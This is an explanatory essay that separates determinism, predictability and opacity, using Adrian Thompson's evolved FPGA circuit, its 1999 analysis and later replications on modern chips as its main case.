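# Evolved hardware, opacity and determinism: whether a machine no one can read is less determined or only less understood

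## What is the difference between determined, predictable and understood?

In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to produce an electronic circuit that could tell two audio tones apart. A genetic algorithm is a search program that repeatedly varies candidate designs at random and selects among them by score. Thompson could not explain how the resulting circuit worked.

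Determined, predictable and understood are three different properties. People who retell the story often confuse them, sliding from "nobody can explain this machine" to "nobody can know what it will do", and then to "its parts do not fully settle what it will do". A system is determined, or deterministic, if its complete state at one time, together with the laws or rules it follows, fixes every later state. It is predictable if a given predictor can forecast its behaviour to some stated accuracy. It is understood if a given person or group knows the steps or parts that explain the behaviour, and opaque to them if they do not. Whether a system is determined depends on the system alone, but whether it is predictable or understood can also depend on who is trying to predict or understand it.

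### Determined, and by what

Write s(t) for the complete state of a machine at step t. The machine is determined if there is a function f such that

s(t+1) = f(s(t)).

In a determined machine, each state has exactly one successor. An undetermined machine instead follows a chance rule, P(s(t+1) | s(t)), that gives at least two possible next states a nonzero probability. If the machine takes inputs, either rule depends on them as well as the state, but neither includes a term for an observer.

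Carl Hoefer, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, writes that in a deterministic world, given how things are at one time, "the way things go thereafter is fixed as a matter of natural law". John Earman (2006), in *Aspects of Determinism in Modern Physics*, calls a world deterministic if any two histories that obey its laws and agree at one moment agree at every moment. Alexander Maar (2019), in *Kinds of Determinism in Science*, imagines winding a system back to an earlier state and letting it go again. If the system is deterministic, it takes the same path.

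It is easy to mistake an incomplete description of a system's state for a complete one. Earman gives the equation ẋ(t) = x(t − C), in which the rate of change now depends on the value a fixed time C ago. The value at time zero is consistent with many solutions, and singling out one requires the values over the whole interval from −C to 0. Someone who recorded only the present value would wrongly conclude that the system can evolve in several ways from the same state, because they mistook that value for the whole state. Outside influences cause a similar problem. In Hoefer's example, a woman stays outdoors because a bright star catches her eye. The state of the solar system a month earlier did not determine that she would, because the starlight had not yet reached it. An electronic circuit on a laboratory bench is also open to outside influences, through its power supply and the temperature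 of the room.

Calling something "determined" is incomplete without specifying what determines it. Under Earman's definition, a world is deterministic with respect to a chosen set of physical magnitudes. Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuit depends on a string of bits, the configuration, stored in its memory. Suppose two such chips hold the same configuration but behave differently because one is warmer. Then the configuration alone does not determine the behaviour, but the configuration, voltages and temperature together may well determine it.

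A toy machine steps through four states in order, 1, 2, 3, 4 and back to 1. Its lamp is off in states 1 and 2 and on in states 3 and 4. An observer who sees only the lamp finds that "off" is sometimes followed by "off" and sometimes by "on". The machine is therefore determined when described by its four states, but not when described by the lamp's current reading. The observer can recover the missing information from two successive readings, which together always determine the third.

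A level of description is the set of variables used to describe a system. Lamp readings are one level and the numbered states another; for a chip, the usual two are logic values (the zeros and ones) and voltages. Earman notes that deterministic behaviour at a lower level can underlie chance behaviour at a higher one, and calls inferring indeterminism from observed randomness "fraught with peril". Hoefer illustrates this with an idealised, frictionless billiard table. If someone records only which quarter of the table the ball is in, once every thirty seconds, the sequence looks random. If they record the same ball, moving under the same laws, ten times a second on a grid of two-centimetre squares, the sequence is far from random.

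Determinism in a model is also distinct from determinism in the system it describes. Maar, who builds on the philosopher Stephen Kellert's layered analysis of determinism, points out that a model can be deterministic while the system has some indeterminacy that nobody has noticed. For example, an engineer's table of logic values is a deterministic model of a chip, but whether the silicon behaves deterministically is an empirical question.

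### Predictable, by whom

A claim that something is predictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting, from what data, with how much computing power and time, how far ahead and how accurately. Maar lists what total prediction would require: quantities with exact values, knowledge of the laws, complete information about the state at some time, and the ability to carry out the calculation. Only the first of these is a requirement on the system itself. A predictor who lacks the laws, the data or the arithmetic will fail to predict even a deterministic system, and that failure is not evidence against its determinism.

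Ordinary forecasting needs much less than that list. Babylonian astronomers forecast lunar eclipses from records of earlier ones, without any theory of mechanics. People can often predict a regular process from a long record of its behavior, which is why they can rely on machines they cannot explain. A good forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands the process.

### Understood, or opaque

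The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying or explaining the result. He calls a process essentially opaque, a stronger notion, if the person could not know all those elements, given their nature. Humphreys thinks most large simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because no person or group could examine every operation.

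Both definitions are relative to a knower, and the weaker one is also relative to a time. A process can therefore stop being opaque because someone learns more about it, even if the process itself stays the same. Learning about a process cannot change whether it is deterministic. Humphreys also grants that what counts as relevant depends on the kind of process, and that a step one reader needs in a mathematical proof may be trivial to another. Iñaki San Pedro argues in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that opacity comes in degrees, which fits engineering practice, since engineers usually understand some parts of a machine better than others.

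In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell identified three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. A company or state may keep the workings secret. The people affected may lack the training to read code. Or the system's scale and kind may prevent even trained people with full access from understanding it, because a procedure optimised over a huge number of variables need not break down into the kind of steps people reason in. Disclosure addresses the first and education the second, but neither does much about the third. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) works towards a fuller taxonomy, because the best way to make a system transparent differs from case to case. Thompson had both the configuration bits and the expertise, so his difficulty was not due to secrecy or lack of training.

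Opacity that troubles skilled people with full access is also the subject of Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, who divides its opposite, transparency, into three kinds:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of which algorithm the system carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn its inputs into outputs.
- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code brings that algorithm about.
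- Run transparency is knowledge of what happened in one particular run, on actual hardware with actual data.

Each kind of transparency can be present without the others. Cosmologists had two standard software packages for the same calculation, and coding errors came to light only when somebody compared the results. This was a gap in structural transparency. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the instruments of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt the data. Detecting that corruption requires knowledge of the particular run, because it doesn't appear in the program's code.

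Creel also disagrees with Humphreys's earlier suggestion that a process would become transparent if it ran slowly enough for a person to examine each step. She answers that for a long program this could take more than a lifetime, and that a person who finished would still not know how the steps combine to produce the result. Her example is a neural network that classifies images. Given the input and the network's weights (the adjustable numbers that set how strongly its units affect one another), a person could in principle trace every unit's response and arrive at the final classification. The trace would not show why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each unit contributed. Creel seems right about this. A complete trace predicts the output very well, but the person who carries it out may still be unable to explain it.

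### Four everyday cases

Familiar things show how freely the properties come apart.

| System | Determined? | Predictable? | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mechanical clock | Yes, for practical purposes, by its gears and spring | Yes, by anyone who can tell the time | By a clockmaker; opaque to most owners |
| A pseudo-random number generator with public code and a secret seed | Yes, by the code and the seed | By whoever holds the seed; in practice by nobody else, if the design is sound | By any programmer who studies the code |
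| A radioactive sample | Single decays: no, on the usual reading of quantum mechanics | Single decays: no. The average rate: yes, very closely | By physicists, who know the law of decay |
| A trained dog | Nobody has settled this | By its trainer, for the commands it has learned | In outline; nobody can trace the steps in its brain |

A pseudorandom number generator can be determined and well understood, yet still unpredictable to an outsider who doesn't know its seed. The seed is a starting number that the program turns into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone can read the code, and the same seed always gives the same stream. But a 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to go through them all.

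The dog is the reverse case, and the everyday example closest to Thompson's circuit. Its trainer can confidently predict that it will sit but can't explain how hearing the command makes it do so.

Single atoms in the radioactive sample decay by chance, but the total number of decays is very regular. If physicists expect a million decays in a minute, the count typically deviates by about the square root of that, a thousand, or a tenth of one per cent. The table's "no" under determinism needs its qualification because it remains open to dispute whether quantum events are fundamentally random. Hoefer notes that in one version of quantum theory, named after the physicist David Bohm, particles follow definite trajectories.

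### Why some writers define determinism by prediction

Not everybody uses the words this way. In the early nineteenth century, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the positions of all things at one instant, and is powerful enough to analyse the data. To such an intelligence, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". Laplace begins the passage by claiming that each state of the world is the effect of the one before, and then moves to what a mind could work out.

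Karl Popper defined "scientific" determinism as the doctrine that one could predict the state of any closed physical system at any future instant, to any chosen precision, "even from within the system" (definition quoted in full in *Randomness in Quantum Mechanics*, 2016). On this definition, unpredictability in principle implies indeterminism.

*Chaos and Stochastic Models in Physics* (2016) is probably unfair to Popper in saying that he simply confused determinism with prediction. According to *Versions of Determinism* (2022) by Agassi, who studied under Popper, he deliberately strengthened the bare claim that the future is fixed, which no observation could refute, into something he could argue against. He then argued that a predictor inside the world cannot know its own predictions before it makes them. Adding a second predictor to forecast the first does not help, because the pair then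 counts as one predictor with the same limitation. Agassi objects that Popper refuted only his own strengthened version, when others were available. Popper himself needed the distinction between determinism and prediction, because he conceded that plain, "metaphysical" determinism was irrefutable and so possibly true.

*Positivism in Newtonian Mechanics* (2024), a more recent defence of the predictive usage, goes further and holds that determinism is meaningful only as a statement about knowledge. Its example is the flow of a fluid through a porous material. One can measure how easily a given sample lets fluid through, but on this view the property is deterministic only if one can predict it accurately from parameters such as porosity, the share of the material that is empty space. Two samples of equal porosity can indeed differ in this property. But the question "by what?" already covers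 such cases, because porosity alone does not determine the flow, though the exact shape of the pores may. The proposed usage also has the awkward result that the material would become deterministic once somebody found a better formula.

Hoefer argues in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that, for human beings and other finite agents, determinism and predictability "are simply not logically connected at all". A world could be deterministic even if no one in it could predict its future. No finite intelligence, and not even an infinite one that is itself part of the world, could have the computing power to predict the actual future of a world like this one. Studies of chaos show that forecasting even one small system for a limited time can be impossible. Conversely, parts of a world could be highly predictable even if the world were not deterministic. Hoefer suspects that people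 still equate the two because doing so makes vivid the fear that we lack free will and are marionettes. But if our actions were determined, they would be determined whether or not anyone could predict them. Jean Bricmont's *Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* similarly treats determinism as a matter of how nature behaves and predictability as a matter of what people can observe, analyse and compute.

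Hoefer's "not connected at all" holds as a point of logic, but it is a little strong, because repeatable behaviour under controlled conditions is some evidence for determinism, as his own entry allows. For a machine like Thompson's, the choice of definition matters less than one might expect. Popper defines determinism by whether prediction is possible in principle, and even on that definition, a maker's inability to explain a circuit does not show that it is undetermined.

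### Systems that come without a plan

Trained neural networks, including the language models behind today's chatbots, resemble evolved circuits in a way that affects how well people can understand them. A score guides how both are made, and no one has to decide what a particular part is for. Genetic programming, which applies the evolutionary method to computer programs, builds candidates from a large pool of program fragments, tests each on the task, then randomly swaps parts between the best ones and mutates them before the next round. Creel observes that the results are often long, complex and unintuitive. Training a neural network instead adjusts all the weights by small amounts in whatever direction improves the score.

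Someone who doesn't understand an ordinary machine can consult its drawings, its specification or the engineer who wrote the specification. For an evolved or trained system, the equivalent documents describe the search that produced it. Creel distinguishes the algorithm that guides the learning from the one the system ends up with, and people may know the first in every detail while knowing very little about the second.

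The lack of a plan is neither necessary nor sufficient for opacity. Creel discusses climate models, which people write by hand. Over the years programmers add local fixes that make the model run but have no theoretical motive, until nobody can say exactly what algorithm the whole model carries out. A network with a handful of units, on the other hand, may be easy to read although nobody designed its weights. Without a plan, an explanation has to come from experiments on the finished system, because even a full record of the search, with every candidate and its score, shows only which variants did better and not why.

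## How was a circuit evolved that its maker could not read?

Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the first use of a genetic algorithm directly on the configuration of an FPGA. "Intrinsic" means that the computer scored every candidate by loading it into a real chip and measuring the output, rather than by simulating it. Much of the later difficulty comes from this, because a real chip is subject to all of physics, not only the parts someone has written into a simulator.

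### The chip and the task

An FPGA is a grid of small cells. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, which has 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as "on if both inputs are on", and a few functions of three. It sends each of its four neighbours either its own result or a signal arriving from another neighbour. Eighteen configuration bits set these choices for each cell, so the corner needs 1,800 bits, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different strings. No string could damage the chip, so the program could load any of them.

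The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at +5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could do this easily with a clock to time the input against, or with a resistor and a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. A cell on the chip responds in less than five nanoseconds, and a single cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts at least two hundred thousand times as long. The hundred cells therefore had to form an arrangement that could track a signal much slower than any of them. Thompson reports that many people thought this couldn't be done.

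### The search

The genetic algorithm started from 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. After scoring all 50, it copied the best one unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. It applied crossover with probability 0.7, cutting two parent strings at the same point and joining the front of one to the back of the other. It then flipped bits at random, with an expected 2.7 flips per new string.

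To score a string, the computer reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts, five of each tone, in a new random order every time. An integrator, a circuit that adds up voltage over time, gave one reading per burst. Write i_t for the reading at the end of burst t. Then

fitness = c · | k₁ · (sum of i_t over the five 1 kHz bursts) − k₂ · (sum of i_t over the five 10 kHz bursts) |

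where c is a fixed scaling factor, k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. A circuit scores well if its average output voltage differs a lot between the tones. Because of the absolute value, it doesn't matter which tone gets the high voltage.

The odd-looking constants keep the search from getting stuck on a useless circuit that simply connects its input to its output. That circuit's output is high half the time whichever tone is playing, so the two sums should cancel. In practice the integrator measured the two tones slightly differently, so with both constants set to 1, the circuit got a small positive score. The search got stuck there because no small change led to anything better. Thompson measured the effect and chose constants, differing by about two thirds of one per cent, that give this circuit a score of zero.

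He had also tried a cruder score, which registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those experiments failed. Selection needs a score that rises with very small improvements, and a score based on a threshold does not change until the output crosses it.

### The run

Each test took five seconds, so testing 50 strings in each of 5,000 generations meant 250,000 tests, or about two weeks of continuous measurement. Thompson says the whole experiment took two to three weeks, while he was busy with another project. An oscilloscope on the output pin showed how well the best circuit of each generation performed.

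| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Constant +5 V | Constant +5 V |
| 220 | Copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high parts | The same |
| 650 | High, with occasional low pulses | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,100 | Almost steady +5 V | Mostly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | Mostly high, with strange waveforms | Mostly low, with strange waveforms |
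| 2,800 | Low | High, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | 0 V, apart from rare spikes | +5 V, apart from rare spikes |
| 4,100 | Steady 0 V | Steady +5 V |

No circuit in the first population of 50 could do the task. The best one ignored its input and scored slightly above zero because of measurement noise. As the circuit improved, the way it behaved also changed. By generation 1,100 it handled the low tone neatly, but 300 generations later a messier behaviour that separated the tones better had replaced that one. At some point before generation 2,800, the two voltages swapped.

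The ripple at generation 220 is an early sign of what made the final circuit hard to read. The output was oscillating slightly around a voltage a little below the normal "high", faster than the chip can switch between logic values, and zeros and ones can't describe that. By generation 2,550 the waveforms, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". He saw no further change after generation 4,100, and his final circuit was the best of generation 5,000, which looked perfect on the oscilloscope.

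### Cells that mattered without a wire

Thompson then tried to find out which parts of the circuit contributed to its behaviour. He first traced every path through the cells and wires that could lead to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires lay on such a path.

Next he used clamping, which means fixing one part of a circuit at a constant value to see whether the behaviour changes. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to 0 or 1 and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on. It repeated this with other cells to find the largest set that could all be clamped at once without lowering the score. This left a working core of 32 cells.

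Path-tracing had already ruled out some of those 32 cells because no wire led from them to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit worse. Thompson shaded these cells grey in his diagram. Clamping a grey cell near the top left corner only added some stray pulses or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. Clamping the one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely, although its output goes to no other cell. Two live signals do pass through that cell on their way elsewhere, which may help explain the effect. Thompson thought that the grey cells probably acted on their immediate neighbours, perhaps through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he had tested neither mechanism.

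The count of 32 cells also depends partly on judgement. Clamping certain cells in the top left corner one at a time changed the score by less than the noise, but clamping several together did noticeable harm. For those cells Thompson gave up on the automatic method and watched the oscilloscope for minutes at a time, looking for rare spikes. An observer who tolerated such spikes would have counted fewer cells. Searches of this kind tend to drift towards circuits that most mutations leave unharmed, and a circuit with fewer working cells has fewer places where a mutation can do harm. Thompson suspected that this was why the core was small.

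### Heat, cold and a move across the chip

During evolution the chip's case was at 31.2 °C, give or take five degrees. At 31.2 °C the finished circuit gave a steady +5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz. The output changed gradually between those two frequencies, and both training tones were well outside that range.

Thompson heated the chip to 43.0 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. Both temperatures shifted the changeover region. At 43.0 °C the output for the high tone occasionally dropped to 0 volts for a moment, and at 23.5 °C the output for the low tone jumped briefly to +5 volts. The circuit worked perfectly over the roughly ten-degree range that the population had been exposed to during evolution. This is about what one would expect, because the circuit can measure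 time only by the speed of its own components, which depends on temperature.

He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been best lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back to the old region, its best circuit also got worse, and another member worked perfectly. The cells in the two regions are nominally identical, so how well a circuit worked depended on the particular patch of silicon as well as on its 1,800 bits.

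### Why the circuit was hard to read

What Thompson lacked, with the full configuration in hand, was a level of description at which it added up to an explanation.

Engineers make a chip readable by accepting restrictions before they design it. They split the system into parts that a person can understand separately, limit how the parts can affect each other, and then treat groups of parts as single units in a larger plan. One of the most useful restrictions is a clock, which gives every gate time to settle before the next tick, so nobody has to know what the voltages did on the way or how many nanoseconds each gate took. Designers also avoid connecting gates in ways that would spoil this, particularly in loops. If designers follow these rules, a table of zeros and ones describes the chip correctly.

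The genetic algorithm followed none of these rules, because its scoring did not require them. The evolved circuit has no clock, no separate modules and many feedback loops. A data sheet describes a gate by its logic function, but physically a gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly. Normally it is driven so hard that its output sits at one of two extremes, but when gates are connected in unusual ways, the output can sit anywhere in between. Thompson writes that "the gates are not being used to 'do' logic". When tracing paths, he assumed that an input might matter even if the cell's logic function ignored it, because nobody knew exactly how such cells behave inside unclocked loops.

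A correct description of the circuit at the level of voltages and delays surely exists, but it would be a set of coupled differential equations covering every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon involved. Thompson mentions these equations to explain why people don't design circuits this way, and they explain equally well why such a circuit is hard to read. Measuring the circuit was difficult too. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, a report from the same university, complains that test equipment can reach only a small region of an FPGA. Thompson in effect had a complete parts list and one probe on the output pin, and a closer analysis of the circuit did not appear until 1999.

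### What the retellings add

Most people first hear of this circuit as an anecdote. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which collects 26 accounts of surprising results in machine learning, observes that such stories mostly spread as informal cautionary tales and are seldom formally documented. Thompson's circuit is documented in detail, but the story has still changed in retelling.

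Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) is a lively popular account that gets much of the experiment right, including the population of 50 and the final voltages. It gives 37 working gates, where Thompson gives 32. It also describes five disconnected cells, each of them essential, but Thompson's text doesn't number these grey cells, and he found that clamping some of them hardly mattered. Somebody may have counted the grey cells twice, since 32 plus five is 37, but that is a guess. The article gives magnetic flux as the most likely explanation of how these cells acted, while Thompson named power-supply wiring and electromagnetic coupling and did not choose between them.

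Two other claims about the 1996 experiment have no basis in Thompson's report. They are that the chip went on to learn the spoken commands "stop" and "go", and that the configuration did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. Thompson worried that it might not, but the test he reported moved the configuration to another region of the same chip. The circuit also worked over a ten-degree range, not at one exact temperature as people sometimes say.

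These corrections make the circuit less magical without making it any easier to explain. The bottom right grey cell is strange enough without help.

### The experiment on newer chips

For a long time hardly anyone could check Thompson's work. Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series soon afterwards, and it had been unusual in that the company published what each configuration bit did. Manufacturers of later FPGAs kept that information secret and often encrypted the configurations. According to *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021), this halted the evolution of raw configurations until hobbyists reverse-engineered a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and showed the result in 2015.

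Whitley and his co-authors evolved an oscillator on an iCE40 and then loaded it into three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and oscillated at a different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and the evolved behaviour came back when the chip cooled. The popular claim about other chips is therefore plausible for circuits of this kind, even though Thompson's 1996 results can't support it.

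A hand-designed circuit also varied from chip to chip. It was a ring of cells, each passing its signal to the next, and how it worked was fully understood. On four nominally identical chips it ran at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. The evolved oscillator was much more fragile, but the ring shows that sensitivity to the individual chip is no sign of a mysterious mechanism. This sensitivity comes from letting a circuit run at the natural speed of its parts, with no clock to even out the differences.

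A replication of the tone experiment followed a year later. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA*, Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan (2022) report mapping Thompson's set-up onto an iCE40 and evolving a working tone discriminator. Their system could reconfigure the chip over 130 times faster than earlier attempts. In a companion paper from the same year, *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs*, they note that one evolution experiment can need 250,000 reconfigurations, and they calculate that shortening the files sent to the chip would save more than eleven hours. Their success on a different make of chip is good evidence that Thompson's result did not depend on some peculiarity of one pre-release XC6216.

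Later work has applied the method to other tasks. In *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits*, Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) wired 100 cells together at random, then kept the wiring fixed and evolved only the logic function of each cell. Their best networks recognised handwritten digits from heavily reduced images with almost 60% accuracy. Before evolution, the same kind of network reached about 31%, and only with the help of a separately trained classifier. An ordinary neural network could reach at most about 87% on those images. Another network learned to repeat a stream of bits three steps late, which requires memory. It held the bits in the capacitance of the hardware and in the time that signals took to travel through it, without using the chip's memory blocks. When the researchers repeated an input exactly,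 the fast internal signals were not exactly the same, but the networks could still do their tasks.

The amount of search required still limits all this work. *Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) points out that an evolutionary search has to be repeated in full for every new circuit, and proposes a trained network that adjusts the logic gates directly.

### Does selection have to produce unreadable designs?

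Whether people can read an evolved design seems to depend less on blind search itself than on two choices people make before the search begins: what the search can vary and what the score takes into account. The wider record doesn't support generalizing from Thompson's chip that blind search inevitably produces designs people can't read.

Evolution with even fewer rules than Thompson's can produce a worse result. In *Evolution in Materio*, Harding, Miller and Rietman placed the glass panel from an ordinary liquid-crystal display on a board of switches that could connect any of 64 contacts to the input tone, the measuring device, ground or one of five adjustable voltages. Their genetic algorithm had to find settings that distinguished a 100 Hz tone from a 5 kHz tone. Some runs failed. The best setting gave the right output most of the time, though not stably. The researchers assume that the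 display acted as a network of resistors and capacitors, the kind of timing components Thompson had kept away from his chip, but they could not show that the liquid crystal was responsible at all.

When they reloaded a successful setting into the display, it no longer worked, and the ability returned only after two or three further generations. This makes the display much harder to explain than Thompson's circuit, which was opaque but behaved consistently. His clamping tests depended on that consistency, because he had to load nearly the same string over and over and get nearly the same behaviour.

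Harding and his co-authors also describe an oscillator that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA. It produced a sawtooth wave between about 1.5 and 3.8 volts, where an engineer would expect a square wave. The transistors did not stay at their digital extremes because nothing in the score required it. A score that penalised in-between voltages might have given a more familiar circuit, but it might also have slowed the search.

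Radio chips are a middle case. Engineers normally shape the metal structures on such a chip by adjusting a known template. Karahan, Liu and colleagues at Princeton instead used neural networks for inverse design, which starts from the wanted behaviour and looks for a structure that has it (*Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Nature Communications, 2024). A related conference abstract, *Deep Learning Enabled Generalized Synthesis of Multi-Port Electromagnetic Structures and Circuits*, describes "non-intuitive design spaces" with exponentially more freedom than a template offers. An engineer may well have no idea why such a shape works. But it still follows the textbook physics of electromagnetic fields, and anyone with the layout can compute how it should respond, which Thompson could not do with his 1,800 bits.

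Surprising results can also be readable. Dharna and colleagues retell the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. On move 37, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line of the board, though players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth. Onlookers thought the operator had made a mistake. Players have since studied the move and adopted it. Nobody could read the network that chose the move, but everyone at the table could see where the stone was placed and knew the rules of the game.

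For circuits, the clearest counterexample is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the better versions become the starting point for more changes, so this is evolutionary search in much the same sense as Thompson's. One proposal removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. The proposal was written in Verilog, a language engineers commonly use to describe digital hardware, so the chip's designers could read it line by line and check that the circuit still computed the same results.

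Thompson claimed that his circuit used significantly less silicon than a human designer would have needed for the same job, although he built no designed circuit to compare it with and conceded that a genius might prove him wrong. Any saving came from using delays, in-between voltages and stray coupling between cells. Verilog code for a digital chip is readable but leaves all of these out, so a search confined to such code could not have found Thompson's circuit.

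## Was the evolved circuit any less determined than a designed one?

Three years after the tone experiment, Thompson and Layzell analysed the circuit to find out how it worked. In *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999), they raised the practical worry that selection had acted on only five seconds of behaviour per test. Even a simple electronic system can run normally for a long time and then, with no outside disturbance, change its behaviour, sometimes permanently. A five-second test would almost certainly miss such a change.

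### Taking the circuit apart

They drew the working core left after clamping as a logic diagram, provisionally treating every cell as an ordinary gate. This might have failed, because the circuit's feedback loops run without a clock, which breaks the basic rule of digital design, but it worked. In many of the gates, one input can make the others irrelevant. An AND gate, for example, gives 0 whenever any of its inputs is 0. A high voltage at the circuit's input set off a cascade of such gates, which broke every loop in two regions, labelled A and B. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, all the gates in A and B settled to fixed logic values and stayed there until the input went low.

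The third region, C, supplies the output. It is a loop built around a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While B is static, the multiplexer passes on its own output, which returns to it after about 9 nanoseconds, so the loop can hold a steady 0 or 1.

Thompson and Layzell then fed the circuit single pulses, which it had never received during evolution. A pulse of 50 microseconds, the length of the high half of a 10 kHz cycle, sent the output high, and further short pulses left it high. One pulse of 500 microseconds, the high half of a 1 kHz cycle, sent it low again. The output changed only after the input fell, reaching the correct level within 200 nanoseconds. The length of the gaps between pulses made no difference.

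This is very odd. Regions A and B go static 20 nanoseconds into the pulse, and C sits still as well. Hundreds of microseconds may then pass with nothing apparently happening, yet the output reflects the pulse's length almost as soon as the pulse ends. A circuit that timed the pulse by keeping something moving, such as an oscillation, should have shown activity in the meantime. Thompson and Layzell looked for it in several ways:

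- They measured power consumption. Chips of this type draw current mainly when their internal voltages change, and during the pulse the current fell to its resting level.
- They routed internal signals to an outside pin, one at a time. The extra connection sometimes altered or stopped the circuit, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was still telling pulses apart. They never saw activity during a pulse.
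- Some pulses might be too brief to survive the trip to a pin, so they built a detector for them out of two cells on the chip itself. It caught nothing in any of the loops.
- They simulated the circuit digitally, trying many different delays and stray capacitances. The simulation never learned the pulse lengths apart, though it agreed that the loops go quiet within a few tens of nanoseconds.
- They rebuilt the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, copying the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them. That version failed too, and it was also inactive during the pulse.

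The two failed copies both reproduced the logic and roughly the right delays, so some finer physical property of the FPGA must have stored the pulse length.

Finally, they went back through the evolutionary run to the first circuit that had responded to frequency. Its output stayed low during a pulse, then oscillated at one of two frequencies depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower frequency. The two circuits have identical logic diagrams. The mutations between them changed such things as the source of an input that a cell's logic function ignores. So the ability that the rest of the run refined began with a change that made no difference to the circuit's digital logic.

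### What they explained, and what they could not

The final circuit has a similar pair of oscillations in region A. When the input falls, A's loops restart, and how they behave in the first 100 nanoseconds depends on the length of the pulse. Regions B and C turn that brief difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this part well and reproduced it in simulation.

It also accounts for the grey cells, which mattered even though no wire connected them to the output. The timing of the signals from A to B and C is critical, and every grey cell lies on or beside the path of those signals. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells, so in the real circuit these cells fine-tune the delays.

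Thompson and Layzell did not find where the circuit stores the pulse length. They guessed that it was in a parasitic capacitance, an unintended store of charge somewhere in the chip's structure, which slowly fills or empties during the pulse. They ruled out all circuit activity, including circulating glitches and beats between oscillations. They also ruled out self-heating of the chip, and metastability, in which a circuit stays temporarily between 0 and 1.

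The result is a real example of the lamp whose current reading does not determine its next one. Suppose the output is low and the input has been high for either 40 or 400 microseconds. Every logic value in the circuit is the same in both cases, but when the input falls, the output goes high in one case and stays low in the other. The difference is more likely to come from an unrecorded variable, which affects the behaviour but which the observer does not measure, than from indeterminism. The circuit would have to be called undetermined only if the logic values were taken to be its complete state. Nobody has measured this variable, but it can hardly be erratic, since the circuit sorts the two tones correctly pulse after pulse.

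### A useful conclusion from half an explanation

Thompson and Layzell admitted that they did not fully understand the circuit, but they judged long-term misbehaviour "highly unlikely" because every high half-cycle forces the gates of A and B back to the same fixed values. For a circuit to drift into strange behaviour over hours or months, something has to carry over from cycle to cycle and build up. A five-second test contains about 27,500 pulses, each close to a fresh start, so even a short test is better evidence of long-term behaviour than its length suggests.

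This is not a proof. The reset covers only logic values, and the pulse length is stored in some other form. Region C also holds the previous output during the pulse, so Thompson and Layzell slightly overstate the case when they say the entire circuitry is reset. If the pulse length is stored in an unknown capacitance, and that capacitance changed as the chip aged, resetting the gates would not undo the change. The most likely result would be a gradual shift in the boundary between "short" and "long", similar to the effect of heating the chip. That would be a nuisance in a product, but far less serious than the sudden breakdown they were worried about.

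People usually feel they understand a machine when they can say what each part does. The work of an evolved system may not be divided up this way, and Thompson and Layzell made progress by asking narrower questions, above all whether the circuit's behaviour would last. They compared their tools to those of neuroscience, and clamping has since become familiar in neural network research as ablation. None of this work changed the chip, so the circuit was exactly as determined after the analysis as before it.

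### Chance inside designed chips

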